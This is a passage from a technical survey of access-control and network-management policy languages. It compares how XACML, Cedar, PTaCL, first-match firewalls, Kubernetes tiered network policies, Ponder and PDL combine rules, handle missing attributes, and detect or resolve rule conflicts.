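FOL and Lithium lack independent composition because they can derive a decision from several rules at once. Suppose one rule lets contractors read the staff handbook and another lets everyone who is not a contractor read it. If Dana's request to read it does not include whether Dana is a contractor, each rule by itself gives Not Applicable. But Dana either is or isn't one, so the two rules together grant the request. If both rules were about editing the handbook instead, each would still give Not Applicable for Dana's request, and so would the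 combination. The same individual results can lead to different decisions, so a reader has to consider all the rules together.

FOL is proved safe, but a requester can still gain access by hiding a fact. If the company writes R1 and R2 directly as logical statements, they imply that no account holder is a contractor, since such a person would be both permitted and not permitted to read the merger files. A request stating that Dana is both contradicts the policy, so it returns an error and Dana gets no access. If the request leaves out Dana's contractor status, it succeeds. The proof of safety still holds because it treats a request that contradicts the policy as containing no information. L5 avoids the problem by excluding policies in which a permit and a deny could cover the same request, including any policy containing R1 and R2.

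Ten years later, *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* applied some of these tests to its own language, FACPL. Like Core XACML, FACPL has independent composition but lacks safety and monotonicity. The paper says the lack of these two properties is expected in languages with deny rules and similar combining algorithms.

These verdicts are not a ranking. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi wrote that the right properties depend on how people use a language, and that only user studies could show whether the properties help people understand policies.

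### Testing the three basic algorithms

The next table applies the same tests to lists of simple rules, whose conditions check only that the request contains certain facts.

| Property | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic and total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe | No | Yes | No |
| Independent composition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonic | No | Yes | Only if new rules go at the end |

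First-applicable is unsafe because a missing fact can make the system skip a deny rule and reach a permit rule further down. If R2 is listed before R1, Dana gets the file by not disclosing contractor status.

Permit-overrides passes every test, but its deny rules have no effect when the default is to deny. It also becomes unsafe if a permit has a negative condition, such as "unless the person is a contractor", and the system treats anyone whose status is missing as not a contractor.

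### Why exceptions are a problem

An exception is a rule added to refuse requests that would otherwise succeed. Monotonicity forbids this, so a monotonic language cannot let people add exceptions as separate rules. The company could instead rewrite R1 to permit only account holders who are not contractors, but then the legal department has to edit the IT department's rule. Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran note that access-control models typically support either negated conditions, such as "not a contractor", or deny rules, but not both.

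Safety conflicts with exceptions only if the system treats a missing fact as false. The company could keep the exception safely by having R1 require a record that the person is an employee. Dana would then gain nothing by withholding a status. But every employee would need such a record, and nobody could read the files while the staff directory was offline.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi see an advantage in requiring explicit facts, because a system can start with whatever information it has and, if that is not enough to decide, fetch only what it needs. They suggest the more drastic step of removing deny rules for a designer who wants a safe version of XACML.

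### Withholding an attribute

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi focused mostly on requests left incomplete by accident, such as by a programming error. Crampton and Morisset, in *PTaCL*, focused on deliberate attribute hiding. In their example, a company lets its own staff read confidential files unless they also work for a competitor. Someone who works for both can get access by hiding the job with the competitor.

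Their language therefore distinguishes three results when it checks a condition: the attribute matches, does not match, or is missing. If the attribute is missing, the system keeps every possible decision, much as in the D-algebra, and grants the request only if Permit is the sole possibility. When Dana's status is missing, R2 might return Deny or Not Applicable, so the overall decision under deny-overrides might be Deny or Permit, and the system refuses Dana's request.

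Crampton and Morisset proved that this method works if withholding information can only change a condition's result to "missing". The possible decisions for a shorter request then include all those for the full one, so hiding a fact can never turn a refusal into a firm Permit. They checked the proof with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

However, the assumption can fail when an attribute has several values. Suppose the directory records Dana's groups as "contractors" and "audit team", and R2 looks for "contractors". If Dana hides only that entry, the system still finds a list of groups, so it concludes that R2 does not match. Crampton and Morisset say this partial hiding is hard to detect or prevent in practice, and offer two remedies.

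The first remedy keeps deny-overrides but forbids rule writers to mark attributes as optional, and requires any service that supplies an attribute to send all of its values or none. The company can enforce the second requirement on its own directory, but perhaps not on an outside agency that supplies facts about its contractors.

The second remedy needs no such promise, but it restricts both the conditions and the ways of combining rules. One restriction is that Not Applicable must override Permit. If Dana hides the contractor entry, R1 returns Permit and R2 returns Not Applicable, so the combined result is Not Applicable and Dana is refused. An ordinary employee gets the same two results and is also refused. To give employees access, the company would have to replace R2 with a rule that permits them, and require both rules to return Permit. It could not use the standard deny-overrides algorithm,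 which does not meet the restrictions.

A complete set of operators can also let requesters benefit from withholding facts, in ways that no evaluation method prevents. Such a set must include, for example, an operator that reports a match when two attributes are both missing and "missing" when the requester supplies one of them. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) makes the general point that expressive power can lead to vulnerabilities of this kind.

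Another option is to keep the language unchanged and check individual policies. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool called ATRAP that searches for a case in which hiding attributes helps the requester. If it finds none, it tries to prove that none exists. This suits a company that needs deny rules, since a policy can resist hiding even if its language does not guarantee that every policy will.

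### What Cedar's designers proved

Cedar, Amazon's policy language, always uses deny-overrides and denies any request that no policy permits. AWS presented this as the scheme its customers already knew from IAM. AWS now also uses Cedar to control which tools AI agents can call.

By the tests above, Cedar is deterministic and total and has independent composition, but it is neither monotonic nor safe. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) calls the language safe, but it uses the word for other features, including the priority of forbids and evaluation that always ends with the same answer.

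Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how the developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties of the model:

1. If a request satisfies any forbid rule, Cedar denies it.
2. If a request satisfies no permit rule, Cedar denies it.
3. If Cedar allows a request, the request satisfied some permit rule.
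4. The order of the rules, and any duplicates among them, do not affect the decision.
5. Cedar can skip rules that its indexing method marks as irrelevant without changing the decision.
6. A rule that passes the validator, Cedar's checking tool, never causes a type error if the requests and data match the schema (the description of the expected data).
7. Evaluation always finishes.

These proofs cover the Lean model, not the Rust program that customers run. The developers generate millions of random policies and requests and check that both versions give the same output, which is strong evidence that they match but not proof. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, and random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. The test designed for decisions that involve several rules found none of the 21, so the combining procedure seems to have been among the more reliable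 parts.

### When a forbid rule fails

The first property applies only if the request *satisfies* a forbid rule. Cedar ignores a rule that raises an error, so the proof doesn't cover requests for which R2 raises an error.

This can easily happen by accident. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post for developers, describes a policy that permits all connections but forbids those to an administrative server unless a field called viaAdminNetwork is true. When a connection comes from another network, the application leaves the field out instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule then produces an error, and Cedar allows the connection. Cedar reports the error alongside the decision, but the application has to check for it.

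The validator would catch this mistake if the schema marked the field as optional. But passing the validator does not determine what happens when a fact is missing. The table shows three ways to write R2, with R1 still permitting account holders. All three deny Dana when the records list Dana as a contractor.

| How R2 is written | If Dana's status is missing | Decision | Passes the validator if status is optional? |
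|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid if the status is "contractor" | R2 fails and Cedar ignores it | Allow | No |
| Forbid if there is a status and it is "contractor" | R2 does not apply | Allow | Yes |
| Forbid unless there is a status and it is "employee" | R2 applies | Deny | Yes |

An author who gets an error message for the first version may well switch to the second, which removes the message but still lets Dana in. A design proposal for Cedar includes a rule of the second kind, which forbids anyone but the owner from accessing a private file, and notes that the rule does nothing if the file lacks the attributes it checks. The third version is the safe one, though it also refuses employees whose status is missing.

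Version 0.55.0 of Cerbos, another authorization engine, added a stricter mode that turns an error in a rule's condition into a denial. A Cedar application can do something similar by refusing any request whose response lists an error, as One Cloud Please suggests. Neither measure helps with the second version of R2, which raises no error.

### Newer work on Cedar

The newest proofs about Cedar concern its tools more than its combining procedure. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends the proofs to software that analyses whole policies, for example to check whether a policy denies every request. It does not change the definition of a decision, so a forbid rule that fails to evaluate still has no effect. *AutoCedar* (2026) presents an AI system that writes Cedar policies with feedback from a verifier.

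The Lean theorems about partial authorization, in which Cedar evaluates a request before all the facts are known, are more relevant to Dana. The theorems show that if Cedar reaches a decision at that stage, it would reach the same decision with full information, provided that the request and data fit the schema. Suppose the application marks Dana's attributes as unknown. R1 permits the request, but R2 remains open, so Cedar cannot decide until the application supplies the missing facts. If the application leaves out Dana's status instead of marking it as unknown, Cedar treats it as absent, and the outcome again depends on how the author wrote R2.

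## First-match firewalls and their rule anomalies

The order of the rules never affects a decision in Cedar, but it often does in most firewalls. A firewall controls the traffic between two networks, usually with the first-applicable algorithm, which firewall texts call first-match. Researchers have worked out in some detail how the rules in a first-match list interfere with one another.

### Reading a rule table

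Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet's header contains its protocol, its source and destination addresses, and a port number that identifies the service, such as 443 for secure web pages or 445 for Windows file sharing. A firewall rule sets conditions on these fields and permits or denies the packets that meet all of them.

Suppose the company puts a firewall between its offices and its servers. The office computers have addresses beginning with 10.1, and the servers have addresses beginning with 10.2.0. The merger files are on a file server at 10.2.0.10. All the rules below cover the same protocol.

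| Rule | Effect | Source | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Deny | Contractors (10.1.5.x) | File server | Any |
| F2 | Permit | All offices (10.1.x.x) | File server | Any |
| F3 | Deny | An infected laptop (10.1.7.7) | File server | Any |
| F4 | Permit | All offices | All servers (10.2.0.x) | 443 |
| F5 | Permit | Audit team (10.1.8.x) | File server | 445 |
| F6 | Deny | Any | Any | Any |

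F6 is the default decision written as a rule. If a contractor's computer tries to reach the file server, F1 matches and the firewall drops the packet without checking F2. A packet from any other office computer doesn't match F1 but matches F2, so it gets through. The administrator made F1 an exception to F2 by putting it higher in the list.

Stopping at the first match also saves time. Under deny-overrides, a firewall would have to check every deny rule before permitting a packet. Under first-match, the firewall here permits most traffic to the file server after checking two rules. Many firewalls save more time by remembering permitted connections so that later packets in them can skip the list, as Yuan, Mai and colleagues explain in *FIREMAN*.

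### Four ways for rules to interfere

Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed developed the standard classification of problems in such lists, which they call anomalies. In the fullest account, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, compare two rules one field at a time:

- The rules match exactly if every field is the same.
- One rule is a subset of the other if each of its fields is the same or narrower, and at least one is narrower.
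- The rules are correlated if one is narrower in some fields and wider in others.
- If the rules have no values in common in some field, no packet can match both, so their order doesn't matter.

This assumes that two fields never partly overlap, as the port ranges 100–200 and 150–250 do. The method splits such ranges before it starts.

The next table defines the anomalies, with X as the earlier rule and Y as the later one. Each rule stands for the set of packets it matches.

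| Anomaly | Effects of X and Y | Condition | Where it occurs | Rating by Al-Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Different | Y ⊆ X | F2 shadows F3 | Error |
| Generalization | Different | X ⊂ Y | F2 generalizes F1; F6 generalizes F2, F4 and F5 | Warning |
| Correlation | Different | X and Y overlap, but neither contains the other | F1 and F4; F3 and F4 | Warning |
| Redundancy | Same | Y ⊆ X, or X ⊂ Y and no rule between them overlaps X with the opposite effect | F5 is redundant to F2 | Error |

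Here is what each anomaly does to a packet:

| Packet | Result | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Infected laptop to file server, port 445 | F2 permits it, and the firewall never reaches F3 | Shadowing |
| Contractor to file server, port 445 | F1 denies it, but F2 would permit it if F2 came first | Generalization |
| Contractor to file server, port 443 | F1 denies it, but F4 would permit it if F4 came first | Correlation |
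| Audit team to file server, port 445 | F2 permits it, with or without F5 | Redundancy |

Shadowing is the most dangerous of the four anomalies. Whoever wrote F3 probably believes that the laptop can no longer reach the file server. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which one rule permits all outgoing traffic from a network, and a later rule denies the port used by the MyDoom worm. The deny rule is correct by itself, but it never takes effect. Moving it above the permit rule fixes the problem, and F3 can be fixed the same way.

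Generalization is the normal way to write an exception, so it merits only a warning. A default-deny rule at the end of the list generalizes every permit rule above it. A checking tool would report eight anomalies in these six rules, but only two are errors.

Correlation resembles the conflict between R2 and R3 over Dana, the contractor on the audit team. F1 covers contractors and F4 covers secure web traffic, and whoever wrote them may never have considered a contractor using port 443 on the file server. The firewall still applies whichever of the two rules comes first in the list.

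Researchers disagree about how serious redundancy is. Al-Shaer and colleagues call it an error because extra rules slow the firewall down. Lorenz (2014), in *Paper Discussion*, treats it as a warning, since a narrow rule placed above a wider one can be a deliberate shortcut for heavy traffic. F5 comes after F2, so it isn't a shortcut, but deleting it could still matter. If the company later removed F2 to tighten access, F5 would take effect and the audit team would keep its access to shared files.

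Al-Shaer and colleagues add a fifth anomaly, irrelevance, in which a rule covers traffic that never crosses the firewall, such as traffic between two computers in the same office.

### Finding anomalies automatically

Al-Shaer and colleagues built a tool, the Firewall Policy Advisor, that arranges the rules in a tree. Each level of the tree stands for a field and each branch for a value, so a rule is a path from the root to an effect. When the tool adds a rule, it compares the rule with the existing paths. For F1 and F4, the comparison goes like this:

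1. Source: contractors are part of all offices, so F1 is a subset of F4 so far.
2. Destination: the file server is one of the servers, so F1 is still a subset.
3. Port: "any" is wider than 443, so the rules are correlated.
4. Effect: one denies and the other permits, so the tool reports a correlation anomaly.

In the worst case the tool compares every pair of rules, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, or 15 for this table and 499,500 for a list of 1,000. Lorenz therefore gives the complexity as O(n²). On a 400 MHz computer, the slowest test with 90 rules took about a quarter of a second.

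The tool also helps administrators add rules by placing each new rule after any narrower rule and before any wider one, which would have put F3 above F2. This makes a first-match list behave much like most-specific-takes-precedence. Both leave the order of two correlated rules undecided because neither rule is narrower than the other, so the administrator still has to choose.

Comparing rules in pairs misses some errors. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one rule denies the lower half of a block of addresses, another denies the upper half, and a later rule permits the whole block. The permit never takes effect, but comparing pairs finds only two generalizations. Their tool, FIREMAN, works down the list and keeps track of the packets that no earlier rule has decided. After the two denies, no packets from the block remain, so it reports the permit as shadowed. FIREMAN can also check the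 list against an administrator's statement of what the firewall must block or let through, which comparing the rules with each other cannot do.

FIREMAN stores sets of packets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one bit of a packet at a time. These are usually compact, but Lorenz notes that they grow exponentially in the worst case. Elmallah and Gouda, in *Hardness of Firewall Analysis*, prove that 13 firewall-analysis problems are NP-hard, including finding redundant rules and deciding whether two firewalls are equivalent, so no known method is fast for every rule list. Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker (2026) instead reconstruct from a firewall's logs which rules led to which decisions. Their method shows how a mistake affects real traffic, but misses any mistake that no packet has yet triggered.

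### Several firewalls on one path

A packet has to get through every firewall on its path, so between firewalls any deny wins, even if each firewall uses first-match internally. Suppose the legal department installs a second firewall directly in front of the file server. For traffic from the offices, the original firewall is upstream and the new one is downstream. Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, extended their analysis to such arrangements, and the 2005 paper distinguishes four types of anomaly:

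- **Shadowing:** the upstream firewall denies traffic that the downstream one permits. If the legal department permits one contractor's computer, F1 still blocks it.
- **Spuriousness:** the upstream firewall permits traffic that the downstream one denies. If the legal department blocks port 22, F2 still lets those packets travel as far as the new firewall, which exposes part of the network to unwanted traffic.
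- **Redundancy:** the downstream firewall denies traffic that the upstream one already blocks.
- **Correlation:** the two firewalls have correlated rules, even with the same effect. If one permits the audit team to reach any server and the other permits any office to reach the file server, only traffic from the audit team to the file server gets through. Neither rule states this.

Many of these anomalies are intentional. Yuan and colleagues count only shadowed permits as errors, because someone evidently wanted that traffic to arrive. They point out that an inner firewall often needs to be stricter than an outer one. A redundant deny may also be a sensible backup in case someone misconfigures the other firewall.

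A network may have more than one route between the same two points. If one route to the file server bypasses the legal department's firewall, the firewall's rules apply only to traffic on the other route. Yuan and colleagues call this a cross-path inconsistency. A routing change could then let an attacker in or interrupt a legitimate service, without anyone editing a rule. Checking every route is also slower. Al-Shaer and colleagues needed 20 to 180 seconds for a simulated network with 13 firewalls, though reusing the trees for overlapping routes cut the time by 60–90% when each firewall had 50 rules.

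### Writing the policy as a diagram

In *Structured firewall design*, Gouda and Liu argue that people shouldn't write ordered lists themselves, because it is hard to put the rules in the right order, cover all types of traffic and keep the list short. They propose that the administrator draw a firewall decision diagram, which a program converts into an ordered list.

Each node of the diagram tests one field of the packet. The branches leaving a node carry sets of values, and every path ends in permit or deny. The branches leaving a node must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible value. Each packet therefore follows exactly one path, and the order of the paths doesn't matter. This is a diagram of what the company probably intended:

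- Source is a contractor or the infected laptop:
  - file server: deny
  - another server: permit port 443 and deny other ports
  - any other destination: deny
- Source is any other office computer:
  - file server: permit
  - another server: permit port 443 and deny other ports
  - any other destination: deny
- Source is anywhere else: deny

The branch for contractors must lead to an answer for every destination and port, so the author can't leave out the case of a contractor using port 443 on the file server. A wider permit also can't shadow the deny for the laptop.

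The conversion has five steps, which Jhumka (2018), in *Simple Firewalls*, sets out for students:

1. Merge identical parts of the diagram, such as the two tests for port 443.
2. Mark one branch at each node to go last.
3. Write a rule for each path. A marked branch becomes "any", because the earlier rules have already dealt with the other values.
4. Remove redundant rules.
5. Split any rule that covers several separate ranges, since most firewalls accept only one range per field.

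The marks in step 2 make rule order matter again, because order keeps the list short. Suppose the company wants to let every office computer reach every server, except that the infected laptop may not reach the file server. A first-match list needs two rules, a deny for the laptop's traffic to the file server followed by a permit for everyone. Without order or denies, the firewall needs four permits. Two cover the computers with addresses below and above the laptop's, and two let the laptop reach the servers with addresses below and above the file server's. The choice of marks also affects the maximum length of the list. In an example from a patent document on the method, *System and method of firewall design utilizing decision diagrams*, one set of marks guarantees at most five rules and another guarantees at most four.

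The main obstacle to adopting diagrams is that companies already have rule lists. Al-Shaer and colleagues raise this objection to high-level policy languages in general, since rewriting an existing policy takes far more effort than analysing it. A company that adopts diagrams must also stop its administrators from editing the generated list by hand, or the diagram will no longer describe the firewall. In *Firewall Compressor*, Liu, Torng and Meiners start from the existing list and look for a shorter one that makes the same decisions.

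### Last-match and permit-only designs

Some firewalls, such as BSD Packet Filter, apply the last matching rule. If the company gave this firewall F1 to F6 in the same order, F6, which matches every packet, would block all traffic. Reversing the list would restore the original decisions. Administrators of last-match firewalls therefore write general rules first and exceptions after them, and a new rule at the end overrides earlier rules for every packet it matches. In the company's first-match list, a rule added after F6 would have no effect.

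The drawback of both designs is that no rule can be understood by itself. F4 appears to let every office computer reach every server on port 443, but F1 makes an exception for contractors and the file server. To understand the last rule in a first-match list of 1,000, an administrator may need to read the other 999. Deleting a rule is risky for the same reason. If someone deletes F1, its packets fall through to F2, and contractors gain access to the file server without anyone writing a new permit.

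Removing deny rules avoids this problem. If a policy contains only permits, their order doesn't matter, and each one grants exactly the access it describes. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across a group of machines called a cluster, uses this approach in its NetworkPolicy rules. Each team typically has its own section of the cluster, called a namespace, and writes policies for the units in which its programs run, called pods. If no policy covers a pod, Kubernetes permits all traffic to it. Once a policy covers the pod's incoming traffic, only traffic that some policy permits gets through. The first policy can therefore take access away, but later ones can only add to it.

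### Why Kubernetes added tiers

Without deny rules, the company's security team can't keep other teams' programs away from the merger database, because any developer who can write a policy in that namespace can add a permit. The Kubernetes proposal *KEP-2091* identified a need for both strict rules that developers can't override and default rules that they can. The Kubernetes Network Policy API project first created a separate policy type for each. It has since merged them into one type, ClusterNetworkPolicy, with an Admin tier for the strict rules and a Baseline tier for the defaults.

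Kubernetes checks the Admin tier first, then the teams' own NetworkPolicies, then the Baseline tier. Within the Admin and Baseline tiers it uses first-match, checking policies in order of priority number, lowest first. A matching rule with the action Accept or Deny ends the evaluation, while Pass skips the tier's remaining rules and moves evaluation to the next tier, as the Network Policy API's *API overview* explains.

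| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Admin, priority 10 | Accept traffic from the monitoring system to every namespace |
| Admin, priority 20 | Pass traffic from the audit namespace to the merger namespace |
| Admin, priority 30 | Deny traffic from all other namespaces to the merger namespace |
| NetworkPolicy, written by the merger team | Permit the audit tool to reach the merger database |
| Baseline | Deny traffic between namespaces |

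The monitoring system can reach the merger database whatever policies the merger team writes, while a contractor's program can't reach it even if the team adds a permit. The Pass rule lets the audit tool's traffic skip the ban, and the merger team's permit then lets it through. The Baseline rule denies a program's traffic to a namespace whose team has written no policies, but that team can allow it by writing a permit.

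An Accept rule could have exempted the audit tool from the ban, but it would have taken the decision away from the merger team. *Tiered Network Policy*, by Tigera, which makes the networking product Calico, stresses that an Accept in the Admin tier overrides the teams' policies, whereas an ordinary permit only adds to them. Pass withdraws the security team's objection but still lets the merger team refuse. If the Pass rule's priority number were 40, the ban would shadow it and the audit tool would lose access.

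Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) gives two reasons for merging the Admin and Baseline policy types. The developers had allowed only one Baseline policy per cluster because they saw no use for more, but users turned out to need several. The types were also so similar that keeping them separate duplicated code and wasn't worth the trouble. Baseline policies now have priorities and can use Pass, as Admin policies do.

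The new type appeared in an alpha release in June 2026. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, listed Calico and Kube-OVN among the products that already supported it and expected a beta around KubeCon North America later in the year. Google added it to its Kubernetes service as a preview in August, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*. Network Policy API's *Versioning* warns that the developers may change an alpha version incompatibly or remove it, so early users may have to rewrite their policies.

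## Obligations and event-triggered rules in network management

Firewalls and access-control systems allow or deny attempted actions. Network managers also need some actions to happen without a request, such as backing up computers at night or disabling an account that seems to be under attack. They can write these as event-condition-action rules. When an event occurs, the system checks a condition and, if it holds, carries out an action. The form comes from active databases, which run such rules on their own data. *A Logic Programming Approach to Conflict Resolution in Policy Management* (Chomicki, Lobo and Naqvi, 2000) applies it to network management and electronic commerce.

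A rule of this kind is easier to change than a program. In *Policy Agents*, a talk at Imperial College London, Sloman gives the example of an archiving program that must back up staff computers every night at 1 a.m. A manager can change the time to 3 a.m. without rewriting or stopping the program.

### Ponder's four basic types of rule

Sloman's group at Imperial College designed Ponder, a language for both security and network management. Its rules apply to domains, which are groups of people, programs or machines arranged much like folders. Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, in *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, give examples of each basic type:

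| Type | Purpose | Example | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Permits or denies actions on a target | Trainee test engineers may not run performance tests on routers | The target's access controller |
| Delegation | Lets subjects lend permissions they hold | Network administrators may lend domain administrators the right to enable and disable rules on certain switches for 24 hours | The access-control system |
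| Refrain | Forbids an action that the subject may have permission to perform | Test engineers must not disclose results to analysts or developers while a test is in progress | The subject |
| Obligation | Requires an action when an event occurs | After three failed logins in a row with the same user ID, the security administrator must disable the account and log the ID | The subject |

A delegation rule transfers rights only when an administrator uses it. Trusted software then creates a new permit for the person receiving the rights, and deletes or disables that permit when the administrator revokes the delegation. Because permits can change while the system is running, a check of the original rules may miss a conflict.

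A refrain rule looks like a deny, but the subject, not the target, enforces it. In the example about test results, the targets are the analysts and developers, who would probably be glad to have the results early, so the company has to rely on the test engineers' restraint. Sloman's model assumes well-behaved subjects with no freedom of choice, which is more plausible for a program that executes the rules than for an engineer talking to a developer.

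Ponder's obligations are also broader than XACML's because any event can trigger them, such as the clock reaching 1 a.m., not just a decision about an access request.

### Why permit and deny are not enough

Sloman uses the example of an archiver to show how an obligation can conflict with an authorization. The archiver must back up the staff computers, but the company denies access by default and the security administrator forgot to write a rule permitting the archiver to read the files. When the archiver tries to read them at 1 a.m., every computer denies the request, so the company has no backups even though its access controls work as designed.

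A person who is refused access by mistake will usually complain, but an archiving program may not report the refusal, and the staff might not find out until a disk fails. Ponder lets policy writers add a "catch" clause to an obligation to specify what to do if the action fails, but they have to remember to include it.

The usual combining algorithms don't resolve a conflict between an obligation and a deny rule well. If the deny rule takes precedence, the obligation goes unfulfilled. If the obligation takes precedence, anyone who can write an obligation for a program can also give it access to whatever the obligation mentions. In Ponder, the deny rule takes precedence in practice, because the archiver interprets the obligation while each computer's access controller checks only authorizations.

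Permit rules can also cause problems when no rule denies anything. If one rule permits Lee to approve payments and another permits Lee to sign cheques, Lee can approve a payment and then sign the cheque for it, which makes fraud easier. A combining algorithm doesn't prevent this, because it considers one request at a time and each of Lee's requests gets a Permit.

### Modality conflicts

Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, describe a tool that looks for both kinds of problem. Conflicts like the archiver's are now usually called modality conflicts, because the rules disagree about whether a subject must, must not, may or may not do something. There are three:

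- An obligation requires an action that a refrain rule forbids.
- One authorization permits an action that another denies.
- An obligation requires an action that an authorization denies.

A refrain rule does not conflict with a permit for the same action, because a refrain rule is meant to hold back someone who could otherwise act.

A tool can find possible modality conflicts without understanding what the actions do. It only has to compare the subjects, targets and actions that the rules name. Suppose the company with the merger files adds two rules:

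- The backup program must read every file in /projects at 1 a.m.
- Software accounts may not read files in /projects/merger.

The backup program runs under a software account, both rules concern reading, and the merger folder is inside /projects. The rules overlap in all three respects and have opposite effects, so the tool reports a conflict. Without the report, the company's backups might omit the merger files for months.

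Large systems contain many overlaps, and Lupu and Sloman think it neither possible nor desirable to prevent them all. They use precedence principles to filter out conflicts the system can settle by itself, so the user has fewer to deal with. Sloman describes two such principles, which correspond to deny-overrides and most-specific-takes-precedence.

In Sloman's example, students may not reboot workstations, but a student named Smith may reboot those belonging to a project. The outcome is settled whether the more specific rule wins or the deny wins, so no one needs to see a warning. When Sloman gave the talk, the group had implemented only specificity, although Sloman thought that denies had to win when someone revokes access. Another of Sloman's examples suggests why. A student is suspended from using any student files for a week, but under specificity an older permit for that student's own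 folder would still apply because it is narrower than the suspension.

Lupu and Sloman's longer 1999 paper also considers giving precedence to the nearest rule and using numbered priorities. Numbered priorities can make the system behave inconsistently when several people assign them, as is common in large networks.

Whichever of these principles the company uses, the backup program can copy the merger files only if the access controller acts on the result. If the company decides that the duty should take precedence, it still has to give the backup program access, which amounts to writing a permit.

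### Application-specific conflicts and meta-policies

Lee's two permits are an application-specific conflict. The form of the rules doesn't reveal it, because both are permits and they concern different actions. A tool can find the conflict only if someone has specified that the same person shouldn't both approve payments and sign cheques.

Two managers can also give incompatible orders. Suppose a security manager must stop any server that shows signs of a break-in, and a performance manager must start any server that is down. Both have the permissions they need. When an attacker gets into a server, the security manager stops it, the performance manager restarts it, and the cycle repeats. A check that compares the rules' subjects, targets and actions misses this conflict because the actions are different.

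Sloman's answer is a meta-policy, a rule about other rules. The group wrote meta-policies in Prolog, a logic programming language, to test the set of rules allowed in a domain. One meta-policy could reject any set that lets the same person both approve payments and sign cheques. Another could reject any set that gives two managers separate control over starting and stopping the same server.

Whoever writes meta-policies has to anticipate each bad combination. Meta-policies can also forbid too much if they look only at the rules. For example, a small company may want Lee to approve some payments and sign the cheques for others, but a ban on holding both permits prevents this. The alternative is to keep the rules and check the actions they produce.

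### Constraints and monitors in the Policy Description Language

Researchers at Bell Labs took this approach with the Policy Description Language (PDL), which they used to manage a "softswitch", a switch for telephone networks. PDL rules handled alarms, congestion and the move to backup equipment after a failure. Each rule has the form "event causes action if condition", where the condition is optional. The language has no permits or denies. Its constraints forbid actions from happening together, in the form "never action and action, if condition".

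A program called a monitor enforces the constraints. Chomicki, in *Conflict Resolution in Policy Management*, a talk on the work with Lobo and Naqvi, uses an online shop with three rules and one constraint:

- defectiveProduct causes stop
- orderReceived causes mailProduct
- orderReceived causes chargeCreditCard
- never stop and mailProduct

Suppose a defect report and an order arrive together. The rules call for all three actions, but the constraint forbids stopping and mailing the product at the same time. The monitor can resolve the conflict by dropping actions or ignoring events.

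An action-cancellation monitor starts with an empty set and adds the required actions one at a time, skipping any that would violate a constraint. If it reaches `stop` before `mailProduct`, it adds `stop`, skips `mailProduct` and adds `chargeCreditCard`, so the customer pays for a product that the shop never sends.

An event-cancellation monitor instead builds up a set of events. It first accepts the defect report, because that causes only stop. It then works out that adding the order would cause both stop and mailProduct, so it rejects the order. The shop behaves as if the order had never arrived, and the customer doesn't pay.

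| What the monitor considers first | Dropping actions | Ignoring events |
|---|---|---|
| The defect | Stop and charge | Stop |
| The order | Mail and charge | Mail and charge |

The second row shows that the constraint doesn't determine whether the order or the defect should take priority. If the monitor considers the order first, the shop mails a defective product and still satisfies the constraint. *Monitors for History-Based Policies* (Chomicki and Lobo, 2001) therefore lets the policy author rank actions or events, and the shop would rank the defect above the order. Neither monitor drops anything that could be restored without violating a constraint.

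The shop could try to repair the action monitor by adding "never stop and chargeCreditCard". Chomicki shows why this fails if the shop also charges customers for phone calls. When a completed call arrives at the same time as the order and the defect report, the new constraint blocks the charge for the call too. An event-cancellation monitor without the extra constraint ignores only the order, so the customer is still charged for the call.

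Ignoring events can also give the wrong result. In an example from Chomicki and Lobo, a CD club sends an offer to anyone who enrols and a refusal to anyone who enrols again, and a constraint forbids sending both together. A second enrolment triggers both letters. If the monitor ignores that enrolment, the customer receives neither. If it instead drops actions and ranks the refusal first, the customer correctly receives only the refusal. Chomicki and Lobo conclude that a policy system should offer both methods.

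Either kind of monitor can also delay instead of cancel. If two aircraft request the same runway, a delay monitor grants one request and holds the other until it no longer conflicts. Chomicki and Lobo recommend delay for actions that are unlikely to come up again and still make sense later. Delaying a delivery to a customer who has just closed an account, for example, would be pointless.

### What counts as simultaneous

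The constraints described so far apply only to actions in the same "epoch", a group of events that the system treats as simultaneous. The softswitch starts an epoch with one event and adds any others that arrive within a fixed time. If the limit is one minute, an order that arrives 70 seconds after a defect report falls in a later epoch, so the constraints don't apply and the shop mails the defective product.

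Chomicki and Lobo close this gap with constraints that refer to past epochs. The constraint "never mailProduct and (true since stop)" forbids mailing a product in any epoch after the one in which the shop stopped it, if both actions name the product. The monitor needs some record of earlier epochs to check this, but not the whole history.

A monitor also can't ignore certain events. Chomicki and Lobo give the example of clock events, which always occur. If two clock events cause conflicting actions, a monitor that works by cancelling events may have no way to resolve the conflict.

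A rule triggered by the absence of an event can fire wrongly if the monitor ignores that event. For example, a rule might restart a server whenever its regular "I am running" signal fails to arrive. If the monitor ignores the signal to avoid some other conflict, the server restarts even though it is running. Chomicki avoids this by treating an ignored event as undefined, so that it triggers neither the rules that need it nor the rules that need its absence. XACML separates Indeterminate from Not Applicable for a similar reason.

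### Finding conflicts in advance

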